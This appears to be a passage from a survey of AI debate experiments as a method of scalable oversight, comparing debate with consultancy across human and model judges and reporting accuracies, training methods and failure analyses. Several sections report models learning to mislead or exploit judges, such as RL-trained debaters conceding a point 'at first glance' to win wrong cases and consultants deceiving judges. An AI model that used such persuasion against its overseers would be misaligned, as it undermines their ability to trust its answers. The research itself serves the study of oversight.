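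The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. Unlike judges in most later studies, they could look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Across three groups of questions, sorted by how the researchers had picked the wrong option, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with the quotations added, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, even though half of them came from writers defending the wrong answer, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

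Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had seen the other's case, so neither could point out what was wrong with it. Distrust may also have played a part. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, from the start or after being misled. The short time limit seems a less likely cause, because judges in a pilot were about equally accurate with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

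Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the better half of 32 freelancers after a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges answered once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals. In a comparison condition, they saw the story and the quotations without the arguments.

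Judges could also abstain, which paid best if they were less than 60% sure under the first payment scheme, or less than 75% sure under the second. The table gives the final judgements.

| Payment scheme | What the judge saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstain below 60% | Story, quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
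| Abstain below 75% | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstain below 75% | Story, quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either scheme. Weak writing does not obviously explain this, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above seven out of ten on average for both sides, and 85% to 90% of the rebuttals clearly answered the argument they were meant to answer. The researchers partly blamed the questions. Some had one plainly false answer, which put the writer defending it at a strong disadvantage. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible, though one was better.

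This was still a limited form of debate. The opening arguments came from the earlier study, whose writers knew nobody would reply, and the rebuttal writers knew they had the last word, so neither group had to worry that an opponent would catch them misleading the judge.

### Trained debaters and a judge who can ask questions

Michael and colleagues, from the same university group, changed nearly every part of the setup at once. The judge could no longer read the story. They recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. After each round, the judge now told the debaters how likely each answer seemed, asked them questions, and decided whether to accept a small penalty for another round, so a debater could never count on having the last word.

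One of their questions concerns a Russian spy, Pashkov, who sells small arms to two Cubans. Did he want to use them as scapegoats, or did he want them to cause trouble for the Americans? The debater for the second answer, which is wrong, quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States". After one round the judge put 70% on this answer. The opponent then quoted a later scene, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice stolen from the Cubans in a stolen car, so that suspicion falls on them. The judge moved to 99% for the right answer, remarking that this evidence came later in the story and that the other debater hadn't contested it. In a consultancy on the same question, an adviser assigned the wrong answer used the same remark about a disturbance. There was no opponent to bring up the invoice, and the judge did not reach the right answer. (The researchers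 picked this example to illustrate the difference.)

They ran 413 sessions in all, some with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. The judges were always people.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round, in characters | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.16 |
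| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.17 |

With human debaters, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, even though debates were only 68% as long and revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Judges were also better calibrated after debate, but they were still overconfident when they were most certain. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

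Consultancy looks worse when judges are measured by logarithmic score than by accuracy. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering "50%" immediately. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the consultancy figure, so without it these judges would still have done no better than someone who had learned nothing. They were right three times out of four, but they lost many points when a dishonest consultant convinced them.

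The ten-point gap in accuracy is uncertain. The researchers report p = 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. When they allowed for differences between judges, p rose to 0.0487, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. With so few sessions, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to about 20 points. The sessions were also not fully independent, since several could concern the same story or even the same question. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed consultancy in June, when the participants were already practised at debates and still learning how to question a lone adviser, which may have favoured debate.

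### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers tagged the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions, often more than one per session. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after changing their mind, before anyone could answer their new reasoning.

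In consultancy, by contrast, 52% of the judge's errors were cases where the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues predicted from this contrast that debate should improve with better debaters, who would miss less evidence, and more careful judges, who would wait another round. They expected consultancy to get worse, because a more skilled liar would hide evidence better. The reasoning is plausible, but it rests on few cases. The accuracies imply 24 failed debates and 25 failed consultancies, so "46%" means 11 debates. The honest side's mistakes are also easier to tag in hindsight. A reader who knows the story can see which quotation the honest debater should have used, but to spot a missed opportunity to deceive, the reader has to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge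 would have believed it. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty and accept that some of the judges' success may have come from dishonest debaters who gave up too easily.

### GPT-4 as the debater

When GPT-4 did the arguing, consultancy scored two points higher than debate, but the difference was not significant.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It supplied less than half as much new quotation per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it lower for engaging with its opponent's arguments. It was even worse at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. In feedback sessions, judges shared ways of catching it, such as asking for a summary of the whole story, which could give away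 the right answer. Debate is meant to guard against dishonest consultants that are harder to catch than this.

The researchers read the four conditions together as a trend. When skilled people replace GPT-4, judges' accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy, which matches the prediction. But neither change is statistically significant by itself, and people and GPT-4 differ in much more than skill. GPT-4 may have been poor at lying largely because it was trained to be helpful and honest. The comparison suggested a hypothesis about debater skill that later experiments could test, but it is weak evidence for that hypothesis.

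### What changed between the studies

| | One turn | Two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One speech each | Speeches, then rebuttals by other writers | As many rounds as the judge wants |
| Can the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| People arguing | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
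| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The debaters themselves, with regular feedback |
| Comparison | Same material without arguments | Same material without arguments | A single adviser, assigned a side |
| Effect of debate | None found | None found | 84% against 74% |

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why their result differed. First, their debaters always had to expect another reply, which should discourage lies. Second, their judges could ask for what they needed. Third, their judges had only the debate to rely on, whereas judges who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters, and so give the debaters little attention.

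Pilot debates give some informal support for the second reason. When the judge stayed silent, debaters repeated the same points, judges remained confused about basic matters, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. The evidence on length is weaker. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, not many more than the two that had failed before. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later found that judges of debates between models were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Skill and practice could also explain the change. Because all of these features changed together, we can't tell from the studies which of them mattered.

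The two studies also used different baselines, so their results may not conflict. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed advocates are better than one who may be lying. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which the judge saw only the quotations from both sides, and such a judge might also have reached 84%. Debate's lead can't come from the amount of quotation, since consultants quoted more of the story, but it might come from who chose the quotations. A liar picked all of them in half the consultancies, while an honest person picked some in every debate. Double consultancy, with two advisers who never answer each other, would have separated this benefit from the benefit of rebuttal.

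Testing the changes one at a time with people would have been very slow. The third study took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, and detecting a ten-point difference four times out of five would take about 250 sessions per condition. Michael and colleagues expected experimenters could revise the rules much faster once models could debate. Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story, the certified quotations and the consultancy baseline when they switched to model debaters.

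Finding models that could argue well for a falsehood remained difficult. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a follow-up at New York University in which people who couldn't program judged debates between models about what a piece of code would output. The team dropped the project in that form after two pilots, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions.

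## Stronger model debaters and the hidden passage

Michael and colleagues predicted that judges would do better as debaters improved, but they could only compare human debaters with GPT-4, and the two differ in much more than skill. With model debaters, an experimenter can keep the same judge, make the debaters gradually stronger, and measure how the judge's accuracy changes. Three teams tried this in 2023 and 2024, all using QuALITY stories that the judge could not read.

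### A first attempt at Anthropic

The earliest of these experiments used Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) explains that Anthropic's previous attempts had struggled because the models failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The new debates had only one round, in which the debaters each wrote a speech without seeing the other's, so they could rebut only the most obvious objections.

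Radhakrishnan set three conditions to meet before spending money on training. The debaters had to argue sensibly for both right and wrong answers, and they had to win more often as N grew in best-of-N sampling. The judge had to beat a "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers. The models broadly met these conditions, so Radhakrishnan went on to reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely. One copy of Claude 2 wrote both speeches. The winning speech earned a reward equal to the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing speech received a penalty of the same size.

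Training produced debaters that won more often, but at first they also learned to mislead the judge when defending a wrong answer. They would begin by conceding that the right answer might appear correct "at first glance", and this tended to persuade the judge. Radhakrishnan reports that this stopped being a problem once the judge was also trained on the correct answers to the training questions.

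The trained judge improved from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 new questions, while a blind judge with the same training stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of every strength, so they show the effect of training the judge. To measure the effect of debater strength, Radhakrishnan held the judge at one stage of its training and compared stronger debaters with weaker ones, each debating a copy of itself. Debater strength had no strong effect in either direction, which Radhakrishnan attributed to the models' limited ability. But when the debaters were unequal, judges became much less accurate if the more skilled one had the wrong answer, although the fully trained judge handled these matches better than the others.

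### Making debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues tested debaters with a much wider range of skill. They ran three-round debates between models of different strengths, the best of which was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and improved each model in two ways without training it.

In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes several versions of a speech. The scorer reads each one with a stock sentence in place of the opponent's speech, and the debater uses the version that makes the scorer most confident in its answer. In critique and refinement, a critic with access to the story writes several criticisms of a draft, the scorer picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. Best-of-N worked better, though its benefit levelled off after 16 versions. Neither method uses the correct answers, so any gain in judge accuracy is a by-product of making the debaters more persuasive.

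The researchers measured skill in a tournament of 20 debaters, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend. From the results the researchers computed Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win:

chance that player 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

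where E₁ and E₂ are the ratings. A player rated 100 points higher should win 64% of the time.

### What the judges achieved

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo for the debaters and consultants, with the best of 16 speeches each time.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

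On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model judge's accuracy on its own and its accuracy with the full story. Weaker judges benefited less, so the best automated result came from a judge that was the same model as the debaters but did not have the story.

The human results come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Nobody could judge the same question twice, so the 60% baseline comes from a separate batch of 24 questions and the 28-point gain is only approximate. The comparison with consultancy is more reliable because both conditions used the same questions. Debate's lead over consultancy was clear when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could question the debaters during the debate (p = 0.048).

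Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debate, although Michael and colleagues had suggested that it might explain why their debates worked when earlier ones had not. The judges' confidence, however, could be used to raise accuracy. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same debate question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 95–98%.

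In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues saw the same contrast between debate and consultancy with human debaters.

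### Why better debaters can help a judge

A judge does not automatically benefit when both debaters improve, since the liar improves too. Khan and colleagues therefore gave each debater two further ratings, E_C for its play when defending correct answers and E_I for its play when defending incorrect ones. When a debater faces a copy of itself, one copy plays at E_C and the other at E_I. The Elo formula then gives

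judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)), where A = E_C − E_I.

A is the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. If it is zero, the judge is right half the time, however skilled the debaters are. An advantage of 100 points gives 64% accuracy, 200 points gives 76%, and 300 gives 85%. Training that adds 150 points to both ratings doesn't change the judge's accuracy. Accuracy rises if training adds more to E_C than to E_I, such as 200 points compared with 100, and falls if it adds more to E_I.

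In the tournament, models were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the better debaters. The researchers then had each debater play itself on 400 new questions. The judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters, and the trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. (The formula shows that accuracy in self-play is nearly a restatement of A, so this second result mainly confirms the first on fresh questions.)

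In this task, skill plausibly helps the honest debater more than the liar because, as with the pixels in the digit game, there is usually more material to support the right answer than the wrong one. A strong debater finds supporting material that a weak one may miss. But the number of misleading passages the liar can use depends on the story, and another subject might offer more.

The trend across the 20 debaters is less certain than a single fitted line suggests. The best predictor of persuasiveness was the debater's underlying model, so much of the trend comes from comparing GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models, which are also worse at reading and quoting. When the researchers used a different model, GPT-4-Base, to choose the speeches, accuracy fell and its link with skill weakened.

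The evidence from human judges is even more limited. They were less accurate when they read debates by Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But their accuracy was almost the same for Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, although the two models' Elo ratings were 139 points apart and Claude 2.1 was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. The ratings came from model judges, and Khan and colleagues infer that people and models find different things persuasive.

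Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a similar trend across a wider range of tasks, including when the judge was weaker than the debaters. The increase was smaller than in previous studies, and best-of-N sampling had little effect.

### Why persuasive consultants had the opposite effect

In assigned consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models' earlier training had taught them to argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so selecting the most convincing speeches strengthened the case for incorrect answers more.

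Part of the decline follows from how they measured persuasiveness. Let a be the share of truthful consultants that the judge believes, and b the share of lying ones. If consultants defend each side half the time,

consultant's win rate = (a + b) / 2

judge accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2.

A judge can't believe more than 100% of the truthful consultants, so its accuracy can't exceed 150% minus the consultants' win rate. A judge who agrees with consultants 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time. If such a judge is right 54% of the time, it must believe 94% of the truthful consultants and 86% of the liars. Debate doesn't have this limit because when one debater wins, the other loses.

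Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that GPT-4-Turbo was this kind of agreeable judge. The danger applies to anyone who trains a model on such a judge's approval. But a more sceptical judge might not have lost accuracy at all, so the opposite trends in debate and consultancy could partly reflect this judge's tendency to agree.

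### Training debaters against a calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues began by correcting that habit. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies from the two earlier studies, training it to predict each human judge's verdict and confidence. This judge was more accurate, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. They then left it unchanged while they trained the debaters.

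The researchers built the debaters from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They first trained it to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters, then trained it on debates against itself using a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of outputs written for the same prompt, one better than the other. To get these pairs, they had one side write two alternative speeches at its first turn, then two more at its second turn for each of those, which made four complete debates. A second-turn speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that side, and a first-turn speech's score was the average for the two debates that followed from it.

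Standard DPO records only which speech did better. The modified version also uses the size of the difference. If two speeches, y₀ and y₁, score C₀ and C₁, the model should prefer the first with probability

P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and γ is 7 for debate. Scores of 80% and 60% give a target of 0.80, while 61% and 60% give 0.52, almost no preference. Standard DPO would treat the first speech as the outright winner in both cases.

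The model's own preference depends on how much training has changed the probability of each speech. Write π(y) for the probability that the model now gives to a speech, and π₀(y) for the probability before this stage of training. The model's preference for y₀ is then

P_model = σ(β[log(π(y₀)/π₀(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁))]),

with β set to 0.5. Training brings P_model closer to P. A small extra term in the objective rewards the model for making the better speech more likely.

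The researchers tested successive versions of the debater on 433 questions. The version that had only learned by imitation won 31% of its debates against the others, and the fully trained one won 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the imitator (p < 10⁻⁶). This was the first experiment in which training debaters to win clearly made a fixed judge more accurate. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, winning 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end, but the judge's accuracy did not change. The decline in accuracy that Khan and colleagues saw did not recur with this judge, which was less inclined to agree.

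### How much of the gain needs an opponent

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, which add the features of debate one at a time. The table gives the judge's average accuracy across all stages of training.

| Condition | What the judge does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Reads one adviser, who defends an assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Rates an adviser for each answer separately; the researchers combine the ratings | 72% |
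| Double consultancy | Reads both advisers side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Reads both sides, each of which has seen the other's first speech | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and double consultancy closed seven points of that gap. Hearing the evidence for both answers accounted for about four points, and being able to compare them directly accounted for another three. At most two points are left for anything particular to debate. Rebuttal may not explain even those, because judges were equally accurate after one-turn debates, where neither side could reply.

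The one-turn experiments suggest that an opponent may be useful during training even if its replies don't help the judge. With one turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and the only difference is how the models were trained. From halfway through training onwards, the judge was more accurate with the debaters than with any of the consultants, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant.

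The two kinds of training produced different behavior. During training, debaters nearly doubled how many words they quoted from the story. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this decline was barely significant, and by the end 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. The researchers also tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained against. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the link was much weaker for consultants (0.51). The consultants seem to have learned more about what worked on the original judge. In a debate, a rival speech with better evidence may make empty repetition easier to spot, so that training doesn't reward it.

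In an earlier set of experiments, the same team built 16 debaters from two older open models, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, and ran one-turn debates. The judge was more accurate with more skilled debaters, but the trend was almost the same in double consultancy, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.38). In single consultancy, the trend was flat or slightly upward. More skilled arguers can evidently make a judge more accurate even without an opponent. Accuracy that rises with debater skill is therefore weak evidence for debate unless it fails to rise in double consultancy. The evidence that it fails to rise there comes mainly from one later training experiment with one small model.

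### Good reasoning or good quotations

The main objection to all these experiments is that hiding the story turns debate into a contest to find quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call the judge's handicap artificial and argue that it limits how far such experiments can test the advantages theory predicts for debate. A superhuman AI would also surpass people in areas such as mathematics, logic and creativity.

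Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Khan and colleagues themselves. They ran debates in which models could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, because adding arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that people benefited from quotations but not from the arguments built on them. Of 16 human judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Stronger debaters also used more genuine quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters sometimes invented theirs.

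Longer exchanges did not help either. The model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly with more. If skill in these debates is mostly skill at finding evidence, that would explain why better debaters help the judge, why replies add so little and why double consultancy works almost as well as debate.

The researchers have defended hiding the story from the judge because the judge then can't ignore the debate, and because experimenters can use their most capable model as the judge. These are good reasons to start with this design. But Khan and colleagues settled on this task after their own debates without a hidden text had failed to help judges, so their result shows only that debate can work in a favourable setting.

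A stronger reply is that gaps in information matter in their own right. Someone supervising an AI that has read thousands of pages of records may be able to understand the crucial page but not have time to find it. Khan and colleagues also expect useful debates in any field to rest on evidence the judge can check, such as trusted publications, experimental data or simulator output. In that case, finding good evidence is a large part of an honest debater's job. This reply doesn't cover disputes where all the evidence is visible and the two sides disagree about what follows from it. It also doesn't cover knowledge that a model absorbed in training and can't trace to a source, a difficulty that Khan and colleagues acknowledge.

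It is also unclear whether the advantage comes from arguing for the truth or from arguing for what the debater believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed, and treats this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But it could also mean that a model with a mistaken belief would defend it well, and that making the model a better debater would make the mistake more convincing. A model that has just read the story will usually believe the right answer, so most of these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

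A result from Arnesen and colleagues suggests that the truth keeps some advantage even when the model would prefer to argue against it. Before self-play training, they let their debater choose which answer to defend, and it chose the wrong one on 34% of the questions. After debates on those questions, the judge sided with the right answer 65.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% on the rest. Accuracy rose with debater skill in both groups. The choice is a rough measure of belief, though, because nobody had trained the model to answer the questions.

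All these debaters were built on models from 2023 and 2024. Most of those models were trained to be honest and helpful, and Khan and colleagues consider it unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. Rebuttal may also have mattered little partly because these models engaged poorly with their opponents. Researchers have since trained stronger models to debate on other tasks. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which such training improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

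## Debates in which the judge sees everything

Many people who supervise AI systems will see the same material as the system. A reviewer can read every line of an AI's program or every step of its proof, but may still miss a bug or a gap because they can't always tell whether a step is sound. Hidden-story experiments provide little evidence about whether debate would help such reviewers, since a judge who has seen none of the story can learn from almost any genuine quotation.

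Debate also has to beat a stronger baseline when nothing is hidden. In a hidden-story experiment, debate succeeds if the judge does better than someone who is nearly guessing, even if a judge who had read the story would do better. With no hidden text, the judge who answers alone has already read everything, so the arguments can help only by improving the judge's reasoning or supplying knowledge the judge lacks.

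### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections, reduced each question to one right and one wrong answer, and made about five million calls to language models.

| What the judge can see | Collection | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the debaters quote | QuALITY | Long stories |
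| | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| | GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation that only the debaters can read |
| Everything | GPQA | Very hard science questions, with no explanation for anyone |
| | MMLU | School and college exams |
| | TruthfulQA | Questions chosen to tempt models into common falsehoods |
| | PrOntoQA | Which of two chains of logical steps is sound |
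| | GSM8KQA | Which of two short programs solves an arithmetic problem |
| Everything, including images | MMMU | College-level questions about pictures |

The researchers used GPQA in two forms to compare the same kind of question with and without a hidden text. GSM8KQA is the only coding task, and its programs are simple. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the judge has to choose between two Python functions meant to calculate how many hours she needs for 120 pages. Only one returns the right answer, 5.

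Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. They spoke simultaneously for three rounds, using up to 150 words a turn, and could reason privately before each speech. In assigned consultancy, the same model defended the right answer in one session and the wrong answer in another, while the judge asked it questions. The four judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (roughly equal), and Gemini Pro 1.5, the only one that could read images. All these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

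### Better than consultancy, level with no help

Judges were more accurate after debate than after assigned consultancy, both with and without a hidden text. The evidence is less clear for the image questions. According to the main text, consultancy was significantly worse than the other conditions, but according to an appendix, the difference between consultancy and debate did not have a low p-value on those questions.

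How debate compared with direct answering depended on the task and the judge. The researchers published the accuracies as graphs, so the table shows the direction of each difference and the p-value where they state one.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
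| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, images | – | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The researchers calculated these p-values by repeatedly choosing at random, for each question, whether to swap the two conditions' results, and counting how often this produced a gap as large as the real one.

When the judges could not see the article, debate helped all of them except the weakest. But all four, including a weak model, Gemma 7B, did better when they could read the article themselves than when they relied on a debate between two strong models.

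When judges see everything, the case for debate depends on one of them, GPT-3.5. Its result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with direct answering for four judges on these tasks. Even if debate made no difference to any judge, at least one of four independent comparisons would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance nearly one time in five. The researchers count only the two middle judges as a test of oversight, and they conclude from those two that debate brings a small benefit or none.

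Debate can evidently make a judge less accurate when the judge has little to learn from the debaters, as happened with Gemini Pro 1.5. This judge could often work out the answer alone, and half of what it read in a debate was an argument for the wrong answer.

The researchers suspect that the judges' earlier training favoured direct answering, so they suggest fine-tuning judges on debates. The study offers little direct support for this suspicion. Putting six worked examples of judging in the prompt did not significantly improve accuracy, so if the judges did lack practice, the examples were not enough to make up for it.

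### What the judges got wrong

In the hidden-story experiments, debates often failed because the honest debater left out a decisive passage. When the judge could see everything, the judge was more often at fault. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 from the logic puzzles and 12 from TruthfulQA.

A logic puzzle gives a list of facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and asks whether some conclusion about Fae follows. The researchers created the wrong answer by negating statements in a correct chain of reasoning, changing "is" to "is not". In 11 of the 12 failures, the judge made a logical error of its own, and in the other, the honest debater argued badly. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge did not use that information.

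This is a serious problem for debate, because the original proposal relies on the judge being right about the last small point. In these debates, the honest debater had often narrowed the dispute to such a point and the judge still got it wrong, so a more skilled debater might not have helped. A gap in general ability can't explain the failure, because the judge was a copy of the model that had found the flaw.

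The TruthfulQA failures were more varied. In six of the twelve, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The judge made a logical error in one, and could not have settled the last without outside information. Half of these failures therefore reflect the test questions as much as the debate. But debaters could also exploit ambiguity in real questions, which often leave some room for interpretation.

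Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not improve their accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may lead it to disregard better reasoning in the debate.

### More rounds and better speeches

Cutting debates or consultancies from three rounds to one made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy. In debates, accuracy also didn't fall substantially when each debater used its first attempt at a speech instead of the best of four.

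Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Replies are supposed to expose errors in the opening speeches, so extra rounds should help. Best-of-N is a stand-in for training, so it should show whether stronger competition between debaters helps the judge. The researchers add that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack their opponents' earlier speeches. The best-of-four test was also mild, since the debaters chose among their own speeches.

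In a separate test, the researchers varied the debaters more widely, using four models plus a best-of-four version of the strongest. Each debater gave a single speech, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings. Every debater was more persuasive when it had the right answer. When the text was hidden from the judge, this advantage seemed to grow slightly as debaters became more persuasive, and the judge became more accurate. When the judge could see everything, the advantage did not clearly grow, and both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less.

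The researchers' explanation is that a judge who can't see the text depends on the debaters for information, so their skill matters more. If so, better debaters may lead to better verdicts mainly when the judge relies on them for evidence. The ratings are uncertain, however. GPT-3.5 was rated lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers speculate that Gemini judges favour Gemini debaters.

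### When the model picks its answer

In the open versions of debate and consultancy, the strong model's own answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text questions where the judge saw everything, and 71% of the image questions. The remaining questions are the interesting ones, because the judge needs to notice that the model is wrong.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judges who heard from a lone consultant were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judges followed the model's choice less often, which made them somewhat less accurate when that choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

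Judges were still no more accurate overall with open debate than with open consultancy. On the hidden-text tasks, they were less accurate with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, while weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

As with the credulous judge earlier, accuracy is misleading here, because verdicts that approve right and wrong answers equally often are useless as a reward. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues argue that verdicts from open debate are less likely to reinforce the mistakes a model already makes. They did not train any models, so they could not test whether this advantage lasts once a model optimises against the judge.

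They also found that consultants misled judges more often with wrong answers they had chosen themselves than with wrong answers the experimenter had assigned, probably because the questions a strong model gets wrong are the harder ones. Experiments with assigned sides may therefore make a judge look better at catching errors than it would be in practice.

The choice of sides may matter in another way for mathematics and logic. Fabien Roger points out in *Open consultancy* that some answers require a long calculation whose result nobody can predict. A debater assigned to one side has little reason to do that calculation in front of the judge, since half the time it would support the opponent. An adviser that can pick its side does best to calculate first and then defend the result. Roger gave even odds that such an adviser, after training, would beat debate on GPQA. The open debates of Kenton,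 Siegel and colleagues can't settle this, because the experimenter had assigned the sides in the original transcripts.

### Non-programmers judging code

The coding trial at New York University tested a much larger gap in expertise, with people as judges. The team dropped it after two pilots. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that five non-programmers read a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the right output. They could question the models and use a search engine. The judges had some experience, as they had already taken part in the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues.

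Each judge did two debates and two assigned consultancies per pilot, on the same four questions. The first pilot used fairly easy functions and GPT-4 Turbo. The second used harder functions and Claude 3 Opus.

| | Pilot 1, debate | Pilot 1, consultancy | Pilot 2, debate | Pilot 2, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the right answer | 75.5% | 82% | 65.5% | 70% |
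| Average turns | 5.5 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
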